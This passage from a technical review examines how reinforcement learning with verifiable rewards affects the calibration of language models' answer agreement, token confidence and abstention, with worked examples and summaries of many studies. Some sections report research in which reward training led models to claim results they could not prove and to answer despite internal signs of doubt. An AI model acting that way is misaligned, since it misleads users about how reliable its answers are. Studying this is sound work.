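Take all the questions on which a model's agreement is $c$, and suppose its most common answer is right on a share $a$ of them. Now multiply the probability of every response that gives the most common answer by $e^\tau$, and rescale so that the probabilities again add up to 1. The average loss changes by

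$$\Delta(\tau) = \log(1 - c + c\,e^{\tau}) - a\tau.$$

At $\tau = 0$ the slope of this function is $c - a$, so a small negative $\tau$ lowers the loss if the model is overconfident, and a small positive $\tau$ lowers it if the model is underconfident. Such an adjustment fails to help only if $c = a$, which is the definition of calibration. For example, with an agreement of $c = 0.7$ and an accuracy of $a = 0.6$, the best adjustment lowers agreement to 0.6 and reduces the loss by about 0.023 per question. The paper proves that this equivalence holds under any rule for merging answers.

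The argument then assumes that a well-trained base model has not missed any improvement that was easy to learn, so if the adjustment is easy, the model should already be calibrated. The assumption is plausible because developers choose training runs and stopping points by the same loss, but no one has proved it for real language models.

Whether the adjustment is easy depends on how early the model can predict its own answer. It generates one token at a time, so to make "Paris" less likely as a final answer, it must change the probabilities of the tokens that lead there. Let $g$ be the chance that the response will end in the most common answer if the model writes a particular next token. The adjusted probability of that token is then proportional to

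$$p(\text{token}) \times \bigl(1 + (e^{\tau} - 1)\,g\bigr).$$

The model therefore needs an estimate of $g$ at each step, starting with the first token. To form this estimate, it has to predict which answer it is likely to give, whether or not that answer is correct. This is easy for a question like the capital of France, but the model usually can't predict its answer to a long calculation before carrying it out.

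To test this explanation, the researchers trained small add-ons to five Qwen2.5 base models to output each model's distribution of final answers without any reasoning, using all three response styles on GSM8K. The add-ons did worst for answers that followed reasoning and for full-sentence answers from the smallest model, which also had high calibration error. There were only 15 cases, five of which involved reasoning, so much of the correlation may just reflect the difference between reasoning and answering directly.

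The explanation also requires questions that resemble the training data. Nakkiran and colleagues expect it to fail on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions that people often state confidently in writing.

### What changes under a correctness reward

None of this carries over to reward training, because the argument depends on the loss. Suppose a model cannot tell a group of questions apart, and the answer is A on 60% of them and B on the rest. One version of the model samples A 60% of the time, and another always answers A.

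| | Samples A 60% of the time | Always answers A |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of one response (average reward) | 0.52 | 0.60 |
| Accuracy of the most common answer | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Agreement | 0.60 | 1.00 |
| Agreement minus accuracy of the most common answer | 0 | 0.40 |
| Average cross-entropy loss | 0.67 | infinite |

The first version is right on $0.6 \times 0.6 + 0.4 \times 0.4 = 0.52$ of its attempts. Given enough samples, its most common answer is A, which it gives 60% of the time and which is right on 60% of the questions, so its agreement is perfectly calibrated. The second version earns 0.08 more reward per attempt but is overconfident by 40 points. Its cross-entropy loss would be infinite, because it gives zero probability to an answer that is right on 40% of the questions.

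Training on reward therefore raises the accuracy of single responses without improving the majority vote. As in the earlier 70/30 example, the average reward keeps rising until the model always answers A. With a split of 51% to 49%, always answering A would still be the best policy, though training would take longer to reach it.

A penalty for drifting from the starting model would limit the effect. If the starting model samples A 60% of the time and the penalty has weight $\beta$, the odds of A against B that maximize the penalized objective are $1.5\,e^{0.2/\beta}$, where 0.2 is the difference between how often A and B are right. With $\beta = 0.1$, the model would sample A with probability 0.92 and still be overconfident by 32 percentage points. Ma and colleagues used no penalty in their GRPO runs, so their objective would not have kept the probability below 1.

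Scoring single responses instead of the most common answer would make the first version look overconfident by 8 points (0.60 confidence against 0.52 accuracy), but the second version's gap would still be 40 points.

### Why reasoning can make agreement too low

Base models were underconfident on both mathematics datasets when they reasoned before answering, but calibrated when they answered immediately. On GSM8K, the most common answer was almost always right, but it was often only slightly more common than the others.

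When mistakes are scattered, agreement can understate how often the most common answer is correct. If 60% of traces reach the correct answer and the rest contain different arithmetic slips, each wrong answer may get only a few percent of the samples. The most common answer is then correct nearly every time, although agreement is only 0.6. Next-token training would have favored giving that answer a higher probability, but the model could have done so only by predicting the result of its calculation before starting it.

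Here a correctness reward could improve calibration. If RLVR reduced the slips so that 95% of traces reached the correct answer, agreement would rise from 0.6 to 0.95 and the underconfidence would shrink from 40 points to 5. Higher agreement helps calibration here, unlike in the 60/40 example, because the majority answer was already right. The effect of RLVR on agreement should therefore depend on whether the samples disagree because the model lacks knowledge or because it makes careless mistakes. Instruction-tuned models that reasoned were still underconfident on GSM8K but overconfident on the harder OpenMathInstruct-2.

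Welch and colleagues tested four instruction-tuned vision-language models on questions from four datasets, with and without a request to reason, and sampled ten responses per question. This tests the effect of reasoning, not reinforcement learning, because each model's weights were the same in both conditions. Reasoning raised the ECE of token probability in 13 of the 16 combinations of model and dataset, but lowered the ECE of agreement in all 16. Of the three measures they compared, token probability was the best calibrated in 13 combinations without reasoning, while agreement was the best calibrated with reasoning.

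The contrast is clearest for InternVL3-9B, one of the four models, on MathVista, a set of visual mathematics problems. The ECE of token probability rose from 0.047 to 0.200, while that of agreement fell from 0.179 to 0.125. The model's majority answer was correct 66.0% of the time in both conditions, so agreement did not become better calibrated because of higher accuracy, but probably because the model's answers had become more varied.

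To find out why token probability became less informative, Welch and colleagues masked every mention of the final answer in the reasoning and recomputed the answer's probability. They scored how well the probabilities separated right from wrong answers, where 1 is a perfect ranking and 0 is random. On a set of questions about images, masking raised the score from 0.141 to 0.475, close to the 0.498 measured without reasoning. Masking the same number of random tokens raised it only to 0.210. This fits the earlier finding that the final token mostly copies a conclusion already in the reasoning.

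Nakkiran and colleagues found that reasoning made the calibration of agreement worse in base models. The apparent contradiction with these results could come from the models' different starting points. Without reasoning, the image models were overconfident and the base models were calibrated. If reasoning raises the majority answer's accuracy more than it raises agreement, or lowers agreement at the same accuracy, it will reduce the image models' overconfidence and make the base models underconfident.

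On MathVista, the instruction-tuned version of the vision-language model Qwen3-VL-8B had an agreement ECE of 0.242 and an accuracy of 64% without reasoning, and 0.135 and 74% with it. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking, which its developers trained to reason, had an ECE of 0.082 and an accuracy of 81%. Mean agreement can be at most the sum of accuracy and ECE, which is between 87% and 89% in all three cases. Mean agreement may therefore have stayed about the same while accuracy rose closer to it. The two versions differ in more than reinforcement learning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of RLVR either.

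### Does reward force a model onto one trace?

Ma and colleagues claim more about RLVR than the 60/40 example supports. Their Proposition 4.1 states that, without a term that rewards variety, *any* policy with the highest possible reward puts all its probability on a single correct trace. They conclude that overconfidence is a structural result of this kind of training.

The proposition is false as stated. Suppose a problem has two correct solutions, one by algebra and one by geometry. A model that uses each solution half the time gets a reward of 1 on every attempt, the same as a model that always uses algebra. The proof uses a theorem that a linear objective reaches its maximum at a corner of the set of possible distributions, where each corner is a distribution with a single trace. But the theorem doesn't rule out other maxima, and the paper acknowledges in its detailed appendix proof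 that every distribution over correct traces achieves the same reward.

High agreement also doesn't require collapse onto one trace, since all the traces in a mixture can end in the same answer. If they are all correct, an agreement of 1.0 is calibrated. In the 60/40 example, the reward forces the model onto one *answer*, because A is right more often than B and the model can't tell when B is correct, but the model may still reach A by any number of traces.

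If models do collapse onto one trace, the cause must be in how training proceeds. A simplified model shows one way this could happen. Suppose there are two correct traces with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.1, and one wrong trace with a probability of 0.6. If each trace has its own adjustable score $s_y$, a step of gradient ascent on the average reward $\bar R$ changes that score in proportion to

$$\Delta s_y \propto p(y)\,\bigl(R(y) - \bar R\bigr).$$

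The average reward is 0.4, so with a step size of 1 the scores of the two correct traces rise by 0.18 and 0.06. The ratio of their probabilities grows from 3 to about 3.4, although both receive the same reward. The more likely trace's score rises more because the model samples that trace more often. The growth slows as wrong traces become rare and less reward is left to gain. In a real network, traces share weights, so this is only an illustration.

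*Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (Tomihari, 2026) offers an explanation that does account for shared weights. An update on one example affects another more when the model represents the two similarly. Even unrelated examples had quite similar representations, with an average cosine similarity of 0.66 in Qwen2.5-3B. Tomihari proves that when the similarities are not negative, one part of the update from a rewarded example raises the sampled token more than any other token, even in unrelated contexts. Because the model mostly samples tokens it already favors, this tends to sharpen its distribution. Tomihari also observed that entropy fell during GRPO.

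The proof covers only one of the two parts of the update, and only examples with a positive reward. GRPO also assigns negative advantages, in which case the same mechanism lowers the probability of sampled tokens. So we have a plausible reason for models to become more certain, but not a proof that they must end up with one trace or answer.

Ma and colleagues' measurements do not settle this. During GRPO, the average token-based confidence of Qwen3-8B rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98 on 30 contest problems. They define this confidence as the product of all the token probabilities in a response, but that product could hardly be so high for free-form reasoning. If 0.98 is instead an average per token, the model could still write a different trace every time.

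### Loss of variety during training

Several papers measure how varied a model's responses are during RLVR, usually with entropy. Token entropy is the average uncertainty about the next token. Answer entropy is

$$H = -\sum_a P(a)\log P(a),$$

where $P(a)$ is the share of samples with final answer $a$. Answer entropy is 0 if all the samples agree and 0.67 for a 60/40 split. It usually falls when agreement rises, though the two are not the same.

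Token entropy often falls sharply during reinforcement learning, as *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found when training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO. The variety of word sequences in the responses changed with entropy, with an average rank correlation of 0.88. A small entropy bonus reduced the drop, but doubling it made entropy rise continuously later in training.

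However, a model's wording can become less varied without its answers doing so. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) reports that the largest drops in entropy early in RLVR are in tokens unrelated to the task, and it lists garbled text, mixed languages and badly formatted answers as the typical faults of low-quality responses. A model that stops making these mistakes will have lower token entropy even if its answers still vary as much across samples.

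Token entropy is a poor substitute for measuring agreement because it can move in the opposite direction from answer entropy. In *The Invisible Leash*, Wu, Xuan and colleagues (2025) found that some RLVR models had higher token entropy than their starting models but lower answer entropy, meaning that their answers had become more uniform even though their wording was less predictable. *The Debate on RLVR Reasoning Capability Boundary* (2025) reports a similar mismatch across benchmarks for a model trained with GSPO, a relative of GRPO. Its token entropy was 0.087 on the benchmark where its answers varied least (answer entropy 1.641) and 0.065 on the one where they varied most (4.878).

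The most relevant measurement comes from *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025), which compares two small Qwen2.5 models before and after RLVR using 256 responses per question. Answer entropy dropped noticeably at every level of difficulty, including on questions the starting model almost never got right. On those questions, the samples often converged on a wrong answer. Agreement would become overconfident in this way, although the paper does not compare it with accuracy.

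GRPO can't have directly caused this concentration on a training question where every response in a group was wrong, because all the advantages would be zero. In that case, the concentration must have carried over from other questions, as Tomihari's analysis would suggest. Some of it could also come from formatting. If the starting model often fails to finish or mark its final answer, those failures may count as extra answers and inflate its entropy.

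Wu and colleagues also tested which problems a model can solve when given many attempts. They trained one copy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B with supervised fine-tuning and another with DAPO, another RLVR algorithm, on the same dataset. On the Minerva benchmark, the DAPO model solved 40.8% of problems with one attempt, and the supervised model solved 36.0%. With 256 attempts, the DAPO model solved 55.2% and the supervised model solved 66.9%. RLVR had apparently made rare correct answers rarer. But an answer that appears once in 256 samples hardly affects agreement, so this result concerns lost variety more than confidence.

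### Agreement before and after RLVR

Few studies directly test whether RLVR harms the calibration of agreement. Yu and colleagues include such a test as a baseline for their own method, which adds a reward for agreement among correct answers. They trained a Llama, a Qwen and a Mistral model with a plain correctness reward on 10,000 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several articles. They then tested the models on HotpotQA and three other question sets. They call the starting checkpoint the base model.

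Confidence here is $e^{-H}$, where $H$ is the entropy of the sampled answers after merging equivalent ones. On the same samples, it is never higher than ordinary agreement, which is the share of samples that give the most common answer. For a 60/40 split between two answers, it is 0.51, while agreement is 0.6.

The table gives accuracy and then ECE. The right-hand columns show averages across TriviaQA, MS MARCO and NQ-Open, which the models were not trained on.

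| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after | Other three, before | Other three, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.188 / 0.295 | 0.308 / 0.257 | 0.492 / 0.132 | 0.496 / 0.162 |
| Qwen | 0.236 / 0.305 | 0.255 / 0.301 | 0.364 / 0.244 | 0.366 / 0.243 |
| Mistral | 0.246 / 0.256 | 0.307 / 0.253 | 0.491 / 0.182 | 0.488 / 0.190 |

The changes here are mostly small, although according to the abstract a correctness reward degrades calibration. Averaged over all three models and four datasets, ECE rose from 0.211 to 0.216. Average AUROC changed by between −0.005 and +0.020, depending on the model.

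The average does not show how results differed between familiar and unfamiliar questions. ECE fell for all three models on HotpotQA but rose in seven of the nine other cases. The Llama model changed the most. On HotpotQA, its accuracy rose by 12 points and the upper limit on its mean confidence by 8, so confidence probably rose by less than accuracy. On the other datasets, the limit rose by about 3 points while accuracy stayed almost the same. On NQ-Open, a set of questions that people typed into Google, ECE rose from 0.119 to 0.169 with no real gain in accuracy. One would expect this pattern if training made the model's answers more consistent in general but more accurate only on the kind of question it was trained on.

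The effect is much smaller than the 40 points in the 60/40 example, although confidence had room to rise. Before training, the limits on mean confidence on HotpotQA were between 48% and 54%, far below the ceiling that token probabilities had reached in the Qwen3 models. The example describes the policy with the highest reward, and a short training run may end far from that policy. The test also used factual questions with short answers, so it does not cover long mathematical reasoning, where base models start out underconfident and a rise in agreement could bring confidence closer to accuracy.

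## Confidence shown by declining to answer

When a model can either answer or write "I don't know", its choice shows whether its confidence is above or below a threshold, provided that the prompt states the penalty for a wrong answer and the model acts on it. Without a stated penalty, a model that declines may be unsure or only cautious.

### What one decision implies

Suppose a correct answer scores 1, "I don't know" scores 0, and a wrong answer loses $t/(1-t)$ points, where $t$ is a threshold between 0 and 1. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, propose adding this rule to the instructions of ordinary benchmarks. If the model's answer has a chance $p$ of being right, answering scores on average

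$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}.$$

This is above zero only when $p$ is greater than $t$, so answering beats declining only above the threshold.

With $t = 0.75$, a wrong answer loses 3 points. A model with an 80% chance of being right gains $0.8 - 0.2 \times 3 = 0.2$ points on average by answering, while a model with a 70% chance loses 0.2. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for this threshold, but their formula gives 3. A penalty of 2 corresponds to a threshold of two thirds, as in the test of small Qwen2.5 models by Ghosh and colleagues.)

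### Telling calibration from caution

A single abstention rate cannot show whether a model is calibrated. Suppose two models answer only when their confidence is at least 0.75. Both answer the same 60 of 100 questions, and each gets 48 right. The first has a confidence of 0.80 in every answer, and the second 0.99. The first is calibrated on those questions and the second is overconfident by 19 points, yet both abstain 40% of the time and are right on 80% of what they answer. If the threshold were 0.9, the first model would decline all 60 questions and the second would still answer them.

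Announcing several thresholds therefore gives much more information. Here are invented results for one model on the same 100 questions:

| Announced threshold | Questions answered | Right answers |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 66 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 60 |
| 0.75 | 50 | 43 |
| 0.9 | 20 | 19 |

The model answered 30 questions at a threshold of 0.75 that it declined at 0.9, so its confidence on them should lie between those values. It got 24 of them right, or 80%, which is within that range. Accuracy in the other ranges also fits, at 30% below 0.5, 57% between 0.5 and 0.75, and 95% above 0.9. If the model had got only 18 of the 30 right, or 60%, it would have been overconfident by at least 15 points.

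The calculation assumes that the model would give the same answer at every threshold and that only its decision whether to answer changes. Kalai and colleagues call passing this kind of test "behavioral calibration". They want the prompt to state the threshold because no single model can do best under every hidden penalty unless it is always right. Like ECE, the test checks the level of confidence, not whether the model is more confident in its right answers than in its wrong ones, so a model that is 70% confident in every answer and right 70% of the time would pass.

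### Doubt and the decision to answer

The usual correctness reward, 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, is the same rule with $t = 0$. A guess has an expected score of $p$ and declining scores 0, so declining is never the better choice, and it is worse whenever the guess could be right. Kalai and colleagues prove this for every grader that gives only 1 or 0 and scores abstentions 0, whatever the test-taker believes about the answer. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a later version of the work, makes the same case against accuracy-based evaluation.

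Under this rule, GRPO discourages honest abstention as strongly as wrong answers. Suppose that, of eight responses to a question, one is right, six are wrong and one is "I don't know". The right response gets an advantage of about +2.65, and the other seven get −0.38 each. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) report in *Beyond Binary Rewards* that reinforcement learning often degrades calibration and produces more wrong answers in other domains, and they attribute this to the lack of a penalty for guessing. But GRPO gets no training signal from a question when every response scores 0, so the direct pressure against abstaining comes only from questions the model sometimes solves. If the model also abstains less on impossible questions, that change must carry over from the ones it sometimes solves.

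A model trained this way may answer with a 10% chance of being right because answering pays, without overestimating that chance. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, separate the two stages. The model forms a confidence $C$, and a policy then compares it with a threshold $T$:

$$P(\text{abstain}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(T-C)/\tau}}.$$

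The parameter $\tau$ sets how gradual the switch from abstaining to answering is. In a test with no announced threshold, GPT-4o's estimated $T$ was about 0.77 and its estimated $\tau$ was 0.20, which gives a 70% chance of abstaining at a confidence of 0.6. If training lowered $T$ to 0.3 without changing $\tau$ or the model's confidence, that chance would drop to 18%. Someone who saw only the abstention rate could mistake this drop for a large rise in confidence.

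There is some evidence that models answer despite internal signs of doubt. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain on the unsolvable ones.

Bottman and Oblomkov (2026), in *Honesty Is a Race*, show that reinforcement learning can make a model stop reporting a distinction that its activations still encode. They gave a fine-tuned Qwen2.5 model with 3 billion parameters logic puzzles about whether a statement follows from given rules. The model received a fixed reward for claiming "derivable" without a proof, and when that reward was high enough, it learned to make the claim almost every time. Before training, the researchers had fitted a linear classifier to the model's activations to tell derivable puzzles from underivable ones. After training, the same classifier still usually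 scored derivable puzzles higher, with an AUROC between 0.92 and 0.99. But at its original cutoff, it now labeled 55% to 98% of the underivable puzzles derivable, so training had changed the activations as well as the answers.

### Impossible questions and unknown answers

Abstention tests use two kinds of question that require different abilities. Some questions have no answer as written, because a necessary number is missing or the premise is false, and the model has to detect that flaw. Others have an answer that the model hasn't learned, such as the year an obscure scientist won a prize. Declining these requires the model to estimate whether it can answer correctly.

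Only questions with answers can test calibration in the usual sense. A model has no chance of being right on an unanswerable question, so it should decline at any confidence threshold above zero, and a model that declines everything gets a perfect score on a test made up of such questions. During training, a model could stop pointing out missing information and still judge its own knowledge as well as before.

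### AbstentionBench and reasoning training

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) is the largest test of impossible questions. It combines 20 datasets containing more than 35,000 questions that a model should not answer directly. The questions fall into six groups: unknown answers, false premises, outdated information, subjective questions, missing context and unclear intent. Some are mathematics and science problems with the context deleted. A model can abstain by saying "I don't know", expressing uncertainty or pointing out what is missing. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters judged the responses and agreed with human labels 88% of the time.

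Across 20 models, abstention ranged from nearly all of these questions in one dataset of known unknowns to nearly none in a medical dataset. Larger Llama models were hardly better at abstaining than smaller ones.

Kirichenko and colleagues compared two reasoning models with the instruction-tuned models they came from: DeepSeek R1 Distill with Llama 3.3 70B, and s1.1 with Qwen2.5 32B. The reasoning models abstained 24% less on average, and they abstained less even on mathematics. Developers made both reasoning models by supervised fine-tuning on traces from other reasoning models, so the comparison shows the effect of imitating such traces, although people often cite the figure as an effect of reinforcement learning.

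The Tulu 3 checkpoints provide better evidence about reinforcement learning because they are available after each stage of training. Abstention mostly improved during supervised fine-tuning and preference training (DPO), except on questions with missing context, where it dropped sharply during supervised fine-tuning. Abstention then got worse after the RLVR stage, which trained the model on mathematics and checkable instructions. The 70-billion-parameter versions showed a consistent pattern. Comparing the checkpoints before and after RLVR isolates the effect of that stage, though only for one training recipe.

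Longer reasoning can reduce abstention without further training. Raising s1.1's reasoning limit from 512 to 4,096 tokens increased its accuracy, but its abstention did not improve on the grade-school problems with missing context and fell on another set of unanswerable word problems. Results for OpenAI's o1 at different effort settings were mixed.

The reasoning traces often contained doubts that the final answers left out. A system prompt describing when to abstain made both reasoning and ordinary models abstain more, without making them decline many more questions they should have answered. The models could not have improved this way if they had lost the ability to spot bad questions, so their low abstention rate came at least partly from a tendency to answer even when they could spot the problem.

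### Refusal after reinforcement learning

Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, measured refusal in the same models before and after reinforcement learning. They used PPO to train three Qwen2.5 models and one Llama model on about 40,000 competition mathematics problems, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer. They counted a response as a refusal only if its final answer was exactly "I don't know."

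Refusal rates on unanswerable questions fell for every model after training. On unanswerable word problems, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's rate fell from 30% to 8%. The reductions of more than 80% reported in the paper's summary are relative to low starting rates. Before training, the models' average refusal rates on unanswerable questions were between about 0% and 20%, so they already answered most of these questions.

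Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training problems with unanswerable versions and gave a reward of 1 for refusing to answer them. The table shows the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in percent.

| Test | Correctness reward only | With 10% unanswerable problems |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal, unanswerable word problems | 8 | 85 |
| Refusal, unanswerable factual questions | 9 | 99 |
| Accuracy, grade-school mathematics | 90 | 85 |
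| Accuracy, AMC 2023 | 57 | 50 |

Reinforcement learning reduced refusal here because refusing never earned a reward, so it does not have to reduce refusal in general. The smallest model, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 specialized in mathematics, was an exception. Its refusal rate on the word problems reached only 4% with the 10% mixture, and it needed a 30% mixture before it refused most unanswerable questions.

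Shi and colleagues conclude that the models learned to reason about the limits of their knowledge, since training on mathematics carried over to factual questions. The 99% score is weak evidence for this, because every question in that factual test was unanswerable. A model that had learned to refuse any question that wasn't a normal mathematics problem would score just as well. The model had not learned to refuse everything, since it kept most of its accuracy on the answerable test questions, but those were all mathematical.

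Other researchers also pay for abstention directly. *Abstain-R1* (2026) describes a reward of 0.3 for declining an unanswerable question and another 0.7 for correctly naming what is missing, so a blanket "I don't know" earns less than a third of the maximum. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) uses a reward of 1 for a right answer, −1 for a wrong one and an adjustable amount $r$ for "I don't know". Answering then pays only when $p - (1-p) > r$, or

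$$p > \frac{1+r}{2}.$$

An $r$ of 0 sets the threshold at 0.5, and an $r$ of 0.5 sets it at 0.75.

Even when a reward sets the right threshold for answering, the model may not learn to apply it question by question. Bottman and Oblomkov trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on GSM8K, where every problem has an answer. A right answer scored 1, "I don't know" scored 0, and a wrong answer scored $-\lambda$, where $\lambda$ was a fixed penalty. Before training, the model was right on 70.1% of the problems it answered. If it had to treat all problems alike, answering would score higher on average than declining as long as $\lambda$ was below $0.701/0.299 \approx 2.3$.

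With penalties below that value, the trained model answered nearly everything. With a penalty four times as high, it abstained on at least 99% of problems, including ones it had always solved. That penalty corresponds to a confidence threshold of about 0.90, so a model that applied the rule to each problem would have kept answering the easy ones. The trained model apparently learned to make the same choice on every problem, based on its average accuracy.

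Their analysis suggests this happens because updates carry over between similar questions, so penalties for problems the model fails early in training can also make it less likely to answer easy ones. Once the model stops answering, it no longer samples the correct answers that would have earned a reward. A run with a penalty of about 2.9, somewhat above the level at which the model was predicted to stop answering, still ended with it answering. On the logic puzzles, some runs survived similar conditions because the model's success rate rose during training, while control runs with random rewards of the same average did not. The researchers ran no such control for abstention.

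These are only a few runs of one small model, but they show that the same model can end up answering almost everything or almost nothing depending on the penalty. Neither abstention rate is therefore a good measure of how sure the model is of a particular answer.

### Which measure of confidence predicts abstention?

If abstention depends on confidence as well as policy, another measure of confidence should predict it. Kumaran and colleagues tested this on GPT-4o, Gemma 3 27B, a DeepSeek model and a Qwen model, using 1,000 SimpleQA questions rewritten with four options. The models first had to answer every question. The researchers recorded the probability of the chosen option after temperature scaling, and separately asked the models to state their confidence on a scale of ten phrases. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option that let the models decline to answer.

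GPT-4o got 63.7% of the questions right when it had to answer. When it could decline, it declined 56.6% of them and got 69.1% of the rest right. Accuracy rose by only 5.4 percentage points even though the model skipped more than half the questions, so its decisions to decline only weakly separated the questions it would get wrong from those it would get right. The prompt had encouraged caution by warning that some questions might have no correct option, although every question had one.

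Stated confidence and token probability had a correlation of only about 0.3 to 0.4, so each accounts for roughly 9% to 16% of the variation in the other. In all four models, each measure predicted abstention even after controlling for the other, although stated confidence was worse than token probability at telling right answers from wrong ones. Neither measure can therefore replace the other, and an abstention rate reflects information from both.

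The researchers also changed Gemma's activations along a direction that separated high-confidence from low-confidence questions. Averaged over the layers with the strongest effects, the abstention rate fell from 66.5% at the low-confidence extreme to 7.0% at the high-confidence extreme. They take this as causal evidence that confidence drives abstention. But they built the direction by ranking questions on the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of the option to decline. Moving along it could change the abstention rate just by making that option more or less likely, so the experiment does not cleanly separate confidence from policy.

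In a last experiment, the researchers told the models to decline if their confidence was below a stated threshold, which ranged from 0 to 100%. A test of behavioral calibration would do much the same, but with a scoring rule. All the models abstained more at higher thresholds, but few followed the instruction closely. When its token-probability confidence was 80%, GPT-4o should have switched from answering to declining at a threshold of 80%. According to the fitted model, it already declined half the time at a threshold of 46%. With the original prompt, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold under 80%. The researchers then generated 20 rewordings, and with 13 of them Gemma abstained on more than 80% of questions at the 100% threshold. Since a small change of wording can have such a large effect, a low abstention rate may mean that the model did not follow the instruction.

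*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* compares how well stated confidence predicts whether an answer is right with how well it predicts whether the model later stands by that answer. Each model answered and stated its confidence. It then saw its answer again and chose either to show it to a user or to replace it with "I don't know". In four reasoning models on four benchmarks, stated confidence predicted this choice better than it predicted correctness in 15 of 16 model-benchmark pairs, with a median difference in AUROC of 0.16. In four models without reasoning, the median difference was 0.13 for confidence given as a phrase and close to zero for token probability.

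Part of such a gap would appear even if stated confidence were perfectly calibrated. Suppose a perfectly calibrated model shows every answer it rates above 70% and withholds the rest. Its confidence would perfectly predict whether it shows an answer, with an AUROC of 1, but would predict correctness less well, because some answers rated 90% are wrong and some rated 50% are right.

To rule this out, the study took the models without reasoning and removed the part of their stated confidence that token probability could explain. The remainder still predicted abstention (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (median AUROC 0.49). The study concludes that stated confidence partly reflects how ready a model is to commit to an answer, separately from how likely it judges the answer to be right.

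An error in the model's self-assessment could produce the same result. Suppose two answers each have a 60% chance of being right, but the model rates one at 80% and the other at 40%, and reports and acts on these ratings. The difference between the ratings then predicts which answer the model withholds, but not which one is right. It is therefore hard to tell from the data whether the model has a separate readiness to commit or uses the same mistaken estimate both to state its confidence and to decide whether to answer.

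On either explanation, a stated confidence of 90% is a poor guide to the model's actual chance of being right, because the number partly depends on factors unrelated to correctness. Recalibration can correct the average level but cannot remove the influence of these factors. Training could therefore also raise stated confidence by making a model more likely to answer, even if its evidence for the answers stayed the same. Neither study tests this, because both used finished models and did not compare checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning.

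### Abstention in frontier models

*AA-Omniscience* (2025) introduced a benchmark of factual questions from several professional fields. The questions all have answers, so a model that declines one either does not know the answer or is not sure enough to give it. The net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. A wrong answer lowers the score by as much as a right one raises it, so answering raises the expected score only when the probability of being right is above 0.5.

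The benchmark's "hallucination rate" is the number of wrong answers divided by the total number of wrong answers, partial answers and refusals. It measures how often a model answers when it would have done better to decline, not how often its answers are wrong. A model that answers every question and never gives a partial answer has a rate of 100% even if it is right 99% of the time, and a model that declines every question has a rate of 0%.

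In late 2026, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon had the highest net score on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, at 54, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%. Approximate percentages for the rest of the table can be calculated from the published figures.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Partial or declined | Net score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high effort) | 59 | 5 | 37 | 54 | 11 |
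| Claude Fable 5.1 (maximum effort) | 68 | 22 | 10 | 46 | 69 |

Claude gave more correct answers but also over four times as many wrong ones. It would score higher than the other model only if the penalty for a wrong answer were below about 0.54 points, which corresponds to a confidence threshold of 0.35. Claude may have overestimated its chances on the questions it got wrong, or it may answer even when its confidence is low. Testing it at several announced thresholds could help separate these explanations, but the benchmark applies only one penalty.

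Another Google model, Gemini 4 Argon, had the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%. It was not in the top three on net score, where third place was 46, so it must have answered fewer than half of the questions correctly.

Artificial Analysis (2025), the company that runs the benchmark, reports that the leading models scored only slightly above 0 when the original version came out in November 2025. The current version leaves out questions that had become too easy, which lowers most models' scores, so the rise to 54 understates the improvement. Abstention now also counts in the company's overall ranking of models. Raschka reports that accuracy on this benchmark makes up 10% of the ranking and avoiding hallucination 5%, so a developer can raise a model's overall score slightly by training it to decline.

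## The same models measured in several ways

Some studies take several confidence measures from the same model on the same questions. This rules out differences between models as the cause of any disagreement between the measures, but the disagreement may still come from how the researchers prompted the model, merged its answers or calculated a metric.

### Three readings of OpenAI models in 2024

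Wei, Nguyen and colleagues (2024) made an early comparison of this kind in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models*, the paper that introduced SimpleQA. They asked GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, o1-mini and o1-preview for a best guess and a percentage confidence. They also asked each question 100 times at temperature 1 and recorded how often the most frequent answer appeared.

All four models stated more confidence than their accuracy justified. But o1-preview, which OpenAI had trained with reinforcement learning to reason before answering, was roughly calibrated when judged by answer frequency. Its most frequent answers were right about as often as they appeared.

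The question writers kept only questions that at least one of four responses from earlier OpenAI models got wrong, which made the set unusually hard. This lowers accuracy under both measures, so it doesn't explain why they disagree. The rule for merging answers could explain part of the disagreement, because the researchers counted two answers as the same only if the strings matched. Merging by meaning would raise the frequencies and might make o1-preview look overconfident by the frequency measure too. The paper plots the results without giving ECE values, so the size of the disagreement is unclear.

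Abstention orders the models differently from the other two measures. When allowed to decline, GPT-4o-mini declined 0.9% of the questions and o1-mini declined 28.5%, although both answered only 8% to 9% of all questions correctly. o1-mini also declined three times as often as o1-preview, which was better calibrated by both other measures. These models are finished products, so comparing them doesn't show what reinforcement learning changed.

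### One GRPO run, two kinds of confidence

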